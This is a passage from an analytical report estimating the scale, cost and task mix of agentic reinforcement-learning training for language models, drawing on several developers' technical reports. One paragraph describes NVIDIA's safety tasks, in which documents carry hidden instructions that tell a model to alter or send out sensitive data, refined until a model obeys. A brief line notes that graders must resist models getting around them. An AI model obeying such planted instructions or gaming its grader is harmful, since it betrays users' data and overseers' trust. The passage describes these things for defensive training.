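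Selecting which rollouts to train on can bring the problem back. Microsoft AI also reuses rollouts, fine-tuning a fresh copy of its pretrained model on about a million of them when a run fails or a better pretrained model becomes available. It found that including failed attempts made little difference to performance, so it kept only the successful ones. But if a clean-up command ruins the program half the time, most of the rollouts in which it does so will fail, and the command will look almost harmless among the successes. The comparison measured how well the resulting model solved problems, which wouldn't show whether the model had picked up false beliefs of this kind.

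## How many actions does agentic training contain?

We can count the actions in agentic training by multiplying three numbers:

actions = tasks × rollouts per task × steps per rollout

The repair in the previous section took seven steps. If a model makes 16 attempts at that task and they average seven steps, the task provides 112 actions, and 100,000 such tasks provide about 11 million. The average has to cover every attempt, including those that hit a limit. If a developer goes through its tasks more than once, the number of attempts per task has to include every pass. Counting steps slightly undercounts actions when a model calls several tools in one step, which Microsoft AI's graders encourage.

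We can check the number of rollouts by multiplying the number of weight updates by the rollouts in each. NVIDIA's technical report on its largest Nemotron 3 model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives a batch size of 8,192 for the main RL stage, with 16 rollouts per task. A smaller stage uses 128 tasks and a batch size of 2,048, which is exactly 16 times as many, so the 8,192 must also count rollouts. Each update in the main stage therefore uses 512 tasks, and a thousand updates would take 8.2 million rollouts. Many of these are attempts at mathematics or chat, where the model takes no action in an environment.

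### What developers report

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports the number of tasks most clearly. The table compares its figures with those for Microsoft AI's and NVIDIA's models. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | MiMo-V2-Flash | MAI-Thinking-1 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 27 trillion | 33.55 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Agentic tasks | 320,000 | more than 395,000 | – |
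| Software tasks among them | 120,000 | 265,617 | – |
| Separate settings for the tasks | – | 94,044 code repositories, more than 150 mock services | – |
| Rollouts per task | – | up to 128 | 16 |
| Longest rollout | – | 128,000 generated tokens | 200 turns, 192,000 tokens (software) |

The figure for MAI-Thinking-1 combines 30 trillion tokens from the main stage with 3.55 trillion from mid-training, a late stage with more science, mathematics and code. The other two totals already include their later stages. NVIDIA's length limits apply to a specialist model it trained on software tasks.

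The number of tasks is the best documented of the three factors, but on its own it is a poor guide to the number of actions. Two developers with identical tasks could differ eightfold in actions taken if one made 16 attempts at each task and the other made 128. The 128 is itself slightly uncertain, because Microsoft AI's report is inconsistent about whether it includes the 16 trial rollouts. If it doesn't, the total is 144. The table gives limits on rollout length but no averages.

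Xiaomi trained its software agent on "approximately 120K environments". Its task list contains 90,000 software problems from real sources and 30,000 synthetic ones, 120,000 in total, so the run probably went through each task about once. However, Xiaomi's graph shows the number of environments "consumed", which could include repeats.

### From 102 million pull requests to 265,617 environments

Software tasks are hard to collect even though records of software work are plentiful. Microsoft AI started with 102 million public pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request proposes a change to a program, so each one records an intervention that somebody else made. To let a model make its own change, the company needs a working copy of the program from before the pull request and a test that shows whether the model's change worked.

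| Stage | Remaining | Kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million | |
| Suitable change with an issue report | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
| Working container | 2.08 million | 43% |
| Usable tests | 745,452 | 36% |
| Repeated checks in the training system | 265,617 | 36% |

The first filter keeps merged requests that modify fewer than 15 files, change both code and tests, and link to an entry in a bug tracker. An AI agent then reads each program and writes instructions for building a container that runs it. This fails more than half the time, usually because a build breaks or a required component is missing.

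In the last two stages, Microsoft AI checks the grader. It drops a task if no test changes from failing to passing when it applies the human fix. It then repeats the comparison on the machines that will run the training, where an empty change must fail and the human fix must pass in several trials. Some correct fixes fail here because the training containers have stricter limits on memory, time or network access. The company also drops tasks whose tests give different results between runs. Finally, an agent inspects the tasks and rewrites vague descriptions, some of which contained little more than an instruction to fix things.

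About one pull request in 384 became an environment. A model can read the rest as text but can't act in them. This gives a rough idea of how much harder interventional experience is to get than records, at least in software, where a program is easier to copy and restart than almost anything else. A developer with better tools for building containers would lose fewer candidates. Xiaomi reports that its automated setup succeeded 70% of the time across eight programming languages, although it may have started from a different selection of programs.

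Developers also create new tasks to increase their supply. Microsoft AI writes new problems for containers that worked but had poor descriptions or tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does something similar for its Composer coding models. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method in which an agent deletes a feature from a program, leaving the rest working, and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result. The model began to solve most of its problems during training, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version.

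### A worked estimate

MiMo-V2-Flash's software agent is a convenient example because the number of tasks is known. Suppose that the model made 16 rollouts for each task, as NVIDIA's does, and that a rollout averaged 40 steps and 50,000 tokens. That allows 1,250 tokens per step for the model's reasoning, its command and the output. Then:

- 120,000 tasks × 16 rollouts = 1.92 million rollouts
- 1.92 million rollouts × 40 steps = 76.8 million actions
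- 1.92 million rollouts × 50,000 tokens = 96 billion tokens
- 96 billion ÷ 27 trillion = 0.36% of pretraining

Everything except the number of tasks and the 27 trillion figure is an assumption. The next table changes these assumptions but keeps the 120,000 tasks. Its middle rows use figures reported for the other two models.

| Case | Rollouts per task | Steps per rollout | Tokens per rollout | Actions | Tokens as a share of pretraining |
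|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few short rollouts | 4 | 16 | 20,000 | 7.7 million | 0.04% |
| Central assumptions | 16 | 40 | 50,000 | 77 million | 0.36% |
| Nemotron's software limits | 16 | 200 | 192,000 | 384 million | 1.4% |
| MAI's group size, central lengths | 128 | 40 | 50,000 | 614 million | 2.8% |
| Many long rollouts | 128 | 400 | 500,000 | 6.1 billion | 28% |

The highest and lowest cases differ by a factor of 800. The row with Nemotron's limits is also an upper bound for its kind of training, because it assumes every rollout runs until the model has to stop.

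The highest case is conceivable for the industry as a whole. Cursor says its rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and its example of a long one has hundreds of tool calls. But the highest case is very unlikely for MiMo-V2-Flash. Its context holds 256,000 tokens, so it would have to summarise or discard earlier text during a 500,000-token rollout.

The systems that run the environments also limit the number of actions. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 containers at once. At 10,000 at a time, the 1.92 million rollouts in the central case would take 192 rounds, or four days if 40 steps take half an hour. With 128 rollouts per task, the run would take 32 days. In the highest case, which also has ten times as many steps per rollout, it would take 320 days. Xiaomi could have used more containers or faster ones, but most of a year is too long for a training run for a model of this kind.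 The run could therefore have contained a few hundred million actions, but not several billion.

There is also indirect evidence about the number of steps. At every step the model has to read its whole context again, so the server stores its work on earlier text and reuses it, which engineers call prefix caching. In the central case the context grows by 1,250 tokens a step, and over 40 steps the model reads

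1,250 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,025,000 tokens

Only 50,000 of these tokens are distinct. If the model wrote half of them, the server already processed that half while generating it. That leaves 25,000 tokens to process, so 97.6% of the reading comes from the cache. Microsoft AI reports 97% to 98% on its production RL runs, so 40 steps is realistic. However, about 80 steps would give the same rate if nearly all the text came from the environment, and shared task descriptions raise the rate further.

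Assuming the same rollout lengths, MAI-Thinking-1 would have had much more agentic training than MiMo-V2-Flash. 128 rollouts for each of its 265,617 software tasks would give 34 million rollouts, with 1.4 billion actions and 1.7 trillion tokens, about 5% of its pretraining tokens. Each weight update uses at most 12,000 rollouts, so training on all of them would take at least 2,800 updates. This is possible, since Microsoft AI describes RL runs of thousands of updates. The true total is probably lower, because the same updates also include mathematics and science problems and the company drops many tasks before using them.

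### Actions that never reach the weights

An action can take place in training without changing the model. Microsoft AI's filters on success rates discard many complete rollouts. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, it has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 trials, in which case the company samples the full group of 128 rollouts. About six of these will succeed, but the group needs 13 to reach the 10% minimum, so the company almost always discards it. At 40 steps per rollout, a discarded group contains 5,120 actions that had real consequences but didn't affect the weights.

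NVIDIA instead excludes from the update all tokens from software rollouts that reach the limit on turns or time. This is sensible because the model may have been on the right track, in which case a failing score would penalise good work. But these long, unfinished attempts also contain the most actions.

Loss masking removes even more. If the environment wrote half of the 96 billion tokens in the central case, masking excludes 48 billion tokens of observations from the update. At 0.35 to 0.56 bits per token, a range derived from Shrivastava and colleagues' measurements, these observations would contain 17 to 27 billion bits. The scores of the 1.92 million rollouts contain at most 1.92 million bits. On this rough comparison, developers who mask observations train directly on about one ten-thousandth of the information the environment returned.

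Actions are also awkward to count when one model takes them and another is released to users. Xiaomi trained separate specialists with RL, then combined them by on-policy distillation. In this method the final model writes its own attempts, and a specialist scores each token based on how likely the specialist would have been to write it. Xiaomi can also add scores for the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real repair tasks, the final model rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the RL-trained specialist's 74.2%. NVIDIA saw a similar rise, from 65.8% to 71.7%, compared with 72.5% for a specialist.

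In this stage, NVIDIA's final model takes a single turn on most agentic tasks, so the third factor in the formula falls to one for those tasks. Software, terminal and office tasks would otherwise need many steps, and mixing them with mathematics problems, which need one, made training inefficient. The model chooses an action and a specialist scores it, but the action doesn't have to be carried out. This is like the expert in Silver and Sutton's cake example who rates the recipe without baking it.

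Microsoft AI relied more heavily on imitation. It fine-tuned one model on rollouts from three specialist models, with agentic rollouts making up 9% of the tokens, then ran a short RL stage that concentrated on safety and style. If only actions the learner chose itself count, the released model has little agentic experience, because one of the specialists took the billion or so actions in the estimate.

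The specialist's actions count toward how much acting went into producing the released model's skill, and the benchmark results show that most of the skill transfers. But only the released model's own actions, which are far fewer, can support a claim that it learned from the consequences of what it did.

### Computing power

RL's share of computing power is larger than its share of tokens. Training on a token takes a forward pass through the model to get a prediction and a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a pretraining token takes the equivalent of about three forward passes. In RL the model first has to generate the token, which takes another forward pass. By this count of arithmetic, an RL token takes about a third more computation than a pretraining token.

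In practice the gap is far wider, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. A model can train on thousands of tokens of existing text in parallel, but it has to generate new text one token at a time. Xiaomi points out that chips generating text spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated rollouts and the other 768 updated the weights.

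If a chip that updates the weights processes tokens as fast in RL as in pretraining, that division implies that each token used in an update takes roughly 4,864 ÷ 768 = 6.3 times as much chip time in RL. This ratio already includes the chip time for rollouts that the company generates and discards. It probably overstates the chip time for smaller jobs, since Microsoft AI gives about five to one as the upper end of its range.

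| Training | RL tokens as a share of pretraining tokens | RL chip time as a share of pretraining chip time |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo software agent, central assumptions | 0.36% | 2.3% |
| MiMo software agent, MAI's group size | 2.8% | 18% |
| MiMo software agent, many long rollouts | 28% | 180% |

Reasoning models from 2025 started near the bottom of this range. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at its problems. If each had used 12,000 tokens, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 later used on a competition problem, the total would be 64 billion tokens, or 0.43% of the 14.8 trillion in its pretraining data. The real figure is lower because its responses were short at first. A total of 64 billion tokens would correspond to about 0.6% of pretraining's arithmetic operations and up to 2.7% of its chip time at Microsoft AI's ratio. So the first large reasoning runs used something like one percent of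 pretraining's computing, and none of it went to actions in an environment.

At 6.3 times the chip time per token, RL uses as much computing as pretraining once RL tokens reach about 16% of pretraining tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) claims that the model's post-training used more computing than its pretraining, after Cursor scaled RL up 20-fold from Composer 1 on the same pretrained model. If RL accounts for nearly all of that post-training, Composer 1 used at least very roughly 5% as much computing for RL as for pretraining.

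This comparison gives only a rough number of actions, because every other input to the calculation is a guess. If the base model had read 20 trillion tokens, like Nemotron 3 Ultra, equal compute would mean about 3.2 trillion tokens of RL. At 1,250 tokens per step, that is about 2.5 billion actions, over 30 times the central estimate for MiMo-V2-Flash. A smaller base model would make equal compute easier to reach. Composer 1.5 also reasons at length before acting on hard problems, and rollouts with more reasoning contain fewer actions per token.

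Cursor's announcements show how a developer of closed models can appear open about scale while leaving out key details. Cursor gives no starting figure for the 20-fold increase and doesn't name the base model in that announcement. It also reports a 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks without giving the number of tasks in either version. Cursor does name the base of Composer 2.5, an open model called Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but again gives no count of tasks, rollouts or tokens. An outsider can tell from these ratios that RL is growing quickly, but not whether the model took a hundred million actions or ten billion.

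Even a precise figure for computing power would be a poor measure of experience, because computing can change while the number of actions stays the same. A developer could double the computing by letting the model think twice as long before issuing the same commands and getting the same results. It could also cut the computing sharply by generating tokens faster. NVIDIA generated rollouts 1.46 times faster by adding a small part to the network that guesses several tokens ahead for the full model to check together.

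### Distinct situations

The same central estimate can describe 77 million situations or 120,000, depending on what makes two situations different.

All 16 rollouts of a task start from the same state, and a model is likely to begin most of them the same way, by searching for the code that the problem mentions. Microsoft AI makes its software containers deterministic, so the same command in the same state should return the same output. Running the same search 16 times therefore gives the model no more information about the program than running it once. With the boxes that hold a prize or a frog, by contrast, each opening adds evidence about how often a box holds a prize.

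Exact repeats don't reduce the total much, because once two rollouts have made different edits, nearly every later step differs in some detail. If the 16 rollouts agree for their first five steps and then diverge, each task provides 5 + 16 × 35 = 565 different steps instead of 640, and the whole run provides 68 million instead of 77 million.

Most of those details matter little. If we treat all the steps on one task as a single situation, the run has 120,000 situations. If we count programs instead, the number is smaller still, because one program can supply many tasks. Microsoft AI's 265,617 software tasks come from 94,044 repositories, about 2.8 per repository. Another 130,000 of its tasks share a little over 150 mock services, more than 800 per service. Cursor's method of deleting features can create many more tasks without adding any programs.

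The right unit to count depends on what we hope the model will learn. If we want a better programmer, 94,044 repositories offer a wide range of experience, with different languages, conventions and kinds of bug. But running the tests in a thousand repositories may be closer to repeating one action a thousand times if we want to know whether the model can learn the effects of actions in general.

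## Which kinds of task does the training cover?

Agentic training consists mainly of software work, web search and the use of simulated business tools. Developers mostly train mathematics as single-answer problems, in which the model takes no action in an environment, although people often count it as agentic training. Two developers publish enough detail to check this mix of tasks. Xiaomi sorts its 320,000 agentic tasks by type, and all of Microsoft AI's tasks, described in the previous section, fall into two groups.

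| | MiMo-V2-Flash | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and terminal work | 120,000 (37.5%) | 265,617 (67%) |
| Web search | 150,000 (46.9%) | no separate category |
| Simulated tools and services | 50,000 (15.6%) | about 130,000 (33%) |

Mathematics would be by far the largest category if we also counted single-answer problems. About 2.9 million of Microsoft AI's 5 million questions (58.5%) are mathematics, which is seven times the company's number of agentic tasks.

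### Tasks that change something

Web search is Xiaomi's largest task category. Its search agent can run a query, open a page and find a phrase on it. To create the questions, Xiaomi starts from a person, place or thing, builds a chain of linked facts around it and makes the details vague. A question might ask which river runs through the town where the founder of a certain shipyard went to school. The model has to follow every link to get an answer, and a program can then check that answer.

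Search counts as interventional experience by the tests in the first section, because the model chooses the query and sees what comes back. The model's actions never change a page, though, so it can learn what a query will show but not what happens when somebody changes something. Only the software and general tasks, 53% of the total, let the model's actions affect anything beyond what it reads next.

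Search makes up 47% of tasks but may also contribute a smaller share of the experience. Xiaomi combined specialist models into its final model, and the specialist that did best on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, was trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. NVIDIA also trained its search specialist by supervised fine-tuning. Each kind of task's share of the actions also depends on how many steps it takes. If software tasks averaged 40 steps and the others 10, software would account for 71% of Xiaomi's actions, search for 22% and general tools for 7%.

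Xiaomi based its 90,000 real software tasks on problems that people reported on GitHub. The 30,000 synthetic tasks are probably its terminal tasks, which it made by turning questions from Stack Overflow and related programming help sites into jobs with a container and tests. Xiaomi also trains the model to build web pages, and an AI judge scores a video of each page in use.

The 50,000 general tasks take place in invented applications. Xiaomi generates a set of tools in which some calls need the output of others and some depend on a state the model has to infer. A refund tool, for example, might need an order number from another tool and work only after the parcel has shipped. Xiaomi wrote or generated the requests for these tasks, as it did for the search tasks and the 30,000 terminal tasks. Of the 320,000 tasks, 28% begin with a real person's request.

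### Longer lists of subjects

Other developers list more kinds of environment but don't give the number of tasks in each. NVIDIA's main RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra covers 15 areas. Five clearly involve acting over several steps: terminal use, office work, software engineering, search and general tool use. The other ten include mathematics, science, chat, safety and instruction following, where a model usually only has to write a good response.

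Office work is the area furthest from programming. NVIDIA measures it with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, in which a model reads files and produces work such as a spreadsheet or a report. The main RL stage raised the score from 23.2 to 28.9. The score reached 46.7 only after NVIDIA trained the model to imitate a stronger model's rollouts and then to learn from a specialist trained on the same kind of rollouts. A list of RL environments can therefore include an area where the model gained most of its skill by imitation.

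The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a video-understanding model from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its agentic RL covers code, tools and search, the same three families as Xiaomi's. The tool tasks span more than 150 simulated API domains (an API is the set of commands that one program offers to others). A grader checks whether the model called the tools correctly, whether the database ended up in the right state and whether the result is what the user wanted. Kuaishou randomises the names of the tools and their settings, so the model has to pay attention to what each tool does and can't rely on remembering the names from earlier training. But the number of domains is a poor measure of how different the tools' effects are, because changing a hotel booking and changing a dentist's appointment may both amount to editing one row of a table.

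*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), a study from Tencent and Fudan University, provides the most detailed count by subject. It describes 16,665 tasks in 40 professional domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 1,394 | 8.4% |
| Data and databases | 1,368 | 8.2% |
| Business and enterprise | 1,324 | 7.9% |
| Finance and payments | 1,237 | 7.4% |
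| Advertising and marketing | 983 | 5.9% |
| Science and research | 644 | 3.9% |
| Medical | 243 | 1.5% |
| Food and cooking | 162 | 1.0% |
| Transportation | 80 | 0.5% |
| The other 31 domains | 9,230 | 55.4% |

The domains span many kinds of work, but their names describe only the subject of the files. In every domain, the model gets a folder with an average of 42 files, works through it in about 32 steps and produces more files. Even the cooking and medical tasks involve no physical cooking or contact with patients. The model sees the effects of opening, searching, calculating and writing files, which is close to the experience it gets from software tasks.

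The Tencent study used these environments to collect rollouts from another company's model, GLM 5.3, and fine-tuned two Qwen models to imitate them. The Qwen models therefore learned from records of another agent's actions. A developer could also use the same environments for RL.

### Indirect evidence about closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the composition of their training, so the evidence comes from people in the industry. In a newsletter that Epoch AI publishes, Barber and Denain report what 18 people at environment-building companies and AI developers told them. These people described code and mathematics as the most plentiful environments. One thought the share of mathematics might be shrinking, and another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but training on them transfers less well to other skills.

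Several interviewees expected the most growth in enterprise workflows, meaning office tasks such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record. This is plausible and fits the office tasks in the NVIDIA and Tencent work. But many of the interviewees have a reason to predict growth because they sell environments, and none said what share of training tasks are office tasks. Published models may also be a poor guide to the mix of tasks, because the market for environments is so large. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that their interviewees mentioned, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

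Public collections of environments cover a similar mix of tasks. Prime Intellect, a company that runs an open hub for sharing environments, has offered to pay for new ones. According to Barber and Denain, these are based on well-known benchmarks, tool servers, AI research tasks and textbook questions.

Copied websites are the best-documented purchase. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe companies that hire programmers to reproduce meal-delivery sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host who interviewed Sutton.) They put the price at about $20,000 per site and claim that OpenAI has bought hundreds to train its ChatGPT Agent. They give no source for the claim about OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence than a developer's own report.

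If the claim is right, copied sites could be a big part of OpenAI's agentic training. Barber and Denain note that one copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Three hundred sites with 300 tasks each would provide 90,000 tasks, three quarters of Xiaomi's number for software, and the sites would cost $6 million.

The quality of these copies varies widely. One researcher told Barber and Denain that most people produce a buggy website that isn't useful for training. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, can cost around $300,000. But even a perfect copy of a meal-delivery site reproduces only the website. When the model presses the order button, it gets a confirmation page, but no restaurant receives the order. A model trained there can learn that an empty basket blocks the order, because the copy enforces that rule, but it can't learn that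 restaurants run out of food or that couriers get lost.

Kourabi and Patel agree with the interviewees that demand is highest for code. They also mention environments for chip design, accounting and health records, and growing spending on photography, music and design. Like the Tencent domains, most of these cover new subjects but still involve work on a computer.

### Why these domains came first

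Software happens to meet the practical requirements of RL on language models. The most basic is a quick, inexpensive reset, because several attempts at one task can be compared fairly only if they all start from the same state. Copying a container takes little time or money, but a sales call can't be repeated with the same customer as though the first hadn't happened.

The result of a task also has to be checked automatically. The central estimate for Xiaomi's software agent was 1.92 million rollouts. If a person took ten minutes to grade each one, grading would take 320,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work. Software comes with tests that its programmers wrote for their own purposes, and these can be used for grading. A grader also has to be hard for the model to get around. Barber and Denain's interviewees called this the most important sign of quality, and one said that it takes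 many rounds of revision.

Automatic checking now extends beyond tests, which helps explain the growth of office tasks. The Tencent study uses an average of 22 criteria per task. Programs check facts with one right answer, such as a figure in a spreadsheet, and an AI judge scores the rest. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 rollouts that scored well on both kinds of criteria combined got 22.1 on one benchmark, against 15.6 when only the judge's scores were used to pick the 1,000 rollouts and 14.9 when only the programs' checks were.

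Mistakes have to be harmless, because the model will make a great many of them. Microsoft AI's filter on success rates limits training to groups of attempts in which between 20% and 90% fail. If half of Xiaomi's rollouts failed, the model would have made nearly a million failed attempts at repairing programs. In a container those failures only use up computing time, but nobody would allow that many on live hospital records.

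The model also has to succeed occasionally. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. This is 28% for 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. Developers therefore get a useful comparison from most such tasks only if they make many attempts. A domain in which the model nearly always fails can't start with RL on the final score, however valuable it is. Somebody first has to show the model how, as NVIDIA did with office work, or break the task into parts that it can sometimes manage.

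These requirements favour domains where people already work through a computer. Pretraining has made the model competent in them, programs hold the state, and a copy of the environment is nearly as good as the original. Demand also matters, since developers buy what their customers will pay for. But none of the requirements concerns how much a domain would teach about cause and effect.

### What the training leaves out

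Physical action is almost entirely missing. None of the agentic environments that Xiaomi, NVIDIA and Kuaishou describe contains an object that a model could push or drop. Kuaishou's model was given videos of up to two hours, and one stage of its RL used about 31,000 video samples to reward it for correctly finding when an event starts, ordering events or counting them. The model chose its answers but couldn't change what happened in the videos, so this training is closer to observation than to intervention. Robots do act on objects, and this report covers their data later.

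Laboratory science is the physical domain in which language models come closest to training. Kourabi and Patel describe Periodic Labs, a company building a laboratory whose experimental results will serve as scores for RL. Its system tries ideas in increasingly realistic simulators before running a physical experiment. Medra plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots to supply data to AI developers. OpenAI has shown GPT-5 proposing changes to a laboratory procedure, receiving the results and trying again without a person in the loop. This gave the model interventional experience of the physical world, but it adapted during use, and Kourabi and Patel don't say that the results went into its weights.

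Cost limits laboratory training. Kourabi and Patel put a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, and many take days. If each attempt at a task used one $500 experiment, 64 attempts would cost $32,000. Making 64 attempts at each of 120,000 tasks, Xiaomi's figure for software, would cost about $3.8 billion. Laboratory training will therefore contain far fewer actions than software training unless learning methods become much more efficient. But laboratory results are completely faithful to the real world, because nobody had to write the rules that produce them.

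Rollouts are too short to show effects that take weeks. The longest tasks in these documents, in the data for NVIDIA's terminal specialist, run for up to an hour. Barber and Denain's interviewees expect longer tasks, but they mean tasks with more steps across more programs, which a fast model can still finish in an afternoon. The 983 marketing tasks in the Tencent collection can require a plan, but the model is scored before any customer could have seen the campaign. An environment could simulate a month passing, but its programmer would have determined what happens in that month.

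The same gap exists in software, the domain that training covers best. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests while some have better engineering trade-offs. A bad design usually causes problems months later, when somebody else has to change the program. The rollout is over by then, so a model can take a hundred million actions in software without ever encountering those problems.

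Actions in training can be irreversible only until the environment resets. If a model deletes a file that has no backup, the file is gone for the rest of that rollout, and the tests may fail as a result. Kuaishou's checks on the final state of a database work the same way. This can teach a model to be careful with anything the grader examines. But pass-or-fail scoring doesn't reflect the size of the loss, since destroying a customer's only records and misspelling a function's name both earn zero.

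NVIDIA addresses part of this with a model that specializes in safety. In its tasks, a user asks for something harmless, but the document the model opens to do it, perhaps a patient's chart or a job applicant's CV, contains a hidden instruction. It tells the model to use a different, more sensitive tool, for example to alter data or send it elsewhere. The model passes if it doesn't use that tool in the way the attacker wants. It usefully learns that some actions lose it the score, but the tool is a mock-up, so no real data is altered or sent.

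The attacker in these tasks is also the closest the training comes to including another party with its own aims. NVIDIA had one of its models rewrite each hidden instruction until another model followed it, and kept only the instructions that worked. The text is fixed before the new model trains on it, so the model can learn to ignore hostile instructions in a document, but it doesn't face an opponent who notices the refusal and tries something else.

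More generally, the training lacks real people with their own aims. In NVIDIA's conversations for supervised fine-tuning, a language model plays the user and is told to ask for clarification, challenge an assumption or change the subject. Kourabi and Patel describe software tasks in which a message requesting a new feature arrives halfway through. Both improve on a task that never changes, but a simulated customer has no money at stake and nowhere else to shop. A later section considers how well models can play people. Barber and Denain point out that Cursor can build tasks from data about how its real users work, but a record of what a user wanted can't respond when the model does something the user would have hated.

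Markets combine several of these gaps, because prices depend on what many people decide and a trade can't be undone for free. Barber and Denain give the example of an environment that copies a Bloomberg terminal, the data service that traders rely on. A typical task is to find the five-year growth rate of several companies, and the grader compares the model's figures with the correct ones. The model reads prices, but its actions don't affect them.

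An environment could let the model trade against past prices, but those prices formed without the model's trades. A small purchase would barely have changed them, so the difference is negligible. A large purchase could have moved the price, and the history is observational data that doesn't show what the price would have been if the model had bought.

One of the Tencent tasks comes close to a financial decision but doesn't include its result. The model plays a strategist who must tell an investment committee which kinds of shares to invest in, and in which regions. It gets 297 data files and has to produce a slide presentation, a spreadsheet and a cleaned table of returns. The 23 criteria include treating the code −99.99 as a missing value, comparing regions over the same years, and making a recommendation that fits the evidence. These are good habits for a strategist, but a well-argued recommendation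 that went on to lose money would score as highly as an equally well-argued one that made a profit.

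## Does variety matter more than repetition?

A developer can add actions to agentic training by having the model make more attempts at the same tasks, setting new tasks in the same environments, or adding new environments. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that new environments helped small models most, followed by new tasks and then repeated attempts. This order is more credible than the sizes of the gaps.

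### The same practice spread more widely

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, trained on mathematics problems with Python as a tool, and the researchers tested it on competition problems. They varied one kind of data at a time over a 32-fold range and kept the other two constant:

| What varied | Range | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
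| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 24.7% |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 16.5% |
| Rollouts for each pairing of a task with an environment | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 7.3% |

The exponents describe how quickly failure shrinks as the data grow. The researchers turn the success rate p into a loss, L = −log p, which is zero when the model always succeeds. They then fit

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the amount of one kind of data, α is its exponent and K is a constant. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much of that data the model had, and the rest is reducible. Doubling D multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−α). For environments this is 2^(−0.41) = 0.753, a fall of 24.7%.

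In this design, one task can run in many environments. For example, a model can get the same equation with a Python tool that remembers variables between calls or with one that forgets them. The runs that varied environments or tasks all used 256,000 task-environment pairings with eight rollouts each. That makes 2.05 million rollouts, or about 7 million actions at the average of 3.4 steps. Each environment appeared in 32,000 pairings when there were eight environments, but in only 1,000 when there were 256. The gain from variety therefore can't come from extra practice, because the total stayed the same and the practice in each environment fell.

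Adding rollouts gave the model up to 32 times as much practice but brought the smallest gain. When the researchers gave every run the same number of tokens, the exponent for rollouts fell further, to 0.08. They think extra rollouts mostly reduce the noise in judging which attempts were better, and that a moderate number is enough for this. Scoring several intermediate stages of each rollout made a rollout worth 1.4 to 2.1 times as much. Some repetition is still necessary, since the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

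The order held in all 21 settings that He and colleagues tried. These cover Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, two other model families, two RL methods, and software, web, app and search tasks as well as mathematics. In the 13 settings for which their tables list exponents, the exponent is 0.35 to 0.46 for environments, 0.21 to 0.28 for tasks and 0.09 to 0.13 for rollouts.

The three kinds of data also depend on each other. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain. This matters for developers who generate many tasks from a small set of environments, as Microsoft AI does with its mock services.

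### Success rates that don't fit the exponents

The paper's trial runs give a different impression of how much variety is worth. Before fitting any exponents, the researchers trained the same model with different amounts of each kind of data, looking for values at which a further doubling would add less than two percentage points:

| Kind of data | Amounts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 28.1, 30.4, 31.2, 31.5 |
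| Tasks (thousands) | 2.6, 5.1, 10.2, 20.5 | 27.9, 29.8, 30.9, 31.2 |
| Rollouts per pairing | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 25.4, 28.6, 30.6, 31.0, 31.2 |

A success rate of 31.2% corresponds to a loss of 1.165. The paper puts L∞ at about 0.10, which leaves 1.065 to reduce. If 512 environments cut this by 24.7%, success would rise to about 41%, but in the trial runs it rose to 31.5%. The paper's fuller formula has separate loss terms for environments, tasks, rollouts and model size, so doubling any one of them shrinks only one term. With the paper's constants, it predicts about 34%, which is closer but still a much larger gain than in the trial runs.

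In the trial runs, going from 2 to 8 rollouts added 5.2 points, while going from 64 to 256 environments added 3.1. This comparison favors repetition, because GRPO needs at least two rollouts to compare. Even so, all three curves flatten in much the same way, and they give no evidence that environments are worth several times as much as rollouts.

A mismatch this large makes the exponents' values unreliable. He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, and a direct comparison at equal compute supports it. They trained the 14-billion-weight model with its budget spread over 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 rollouts per pairing, and it reached 51.3% on the mathematics tests. With nearly all of the budget used for rollouts, it reached 42.9%. At budgets up to an eighth of this size, the choice changed the score by only about one point.

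The paper is a recent preprint, and 14 billion weights is small compared with 309 billion in MiMo-V2-Flash and about a trillion in MAI-Thinking-1. However, both of those models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

### New worlds, new structure and new content

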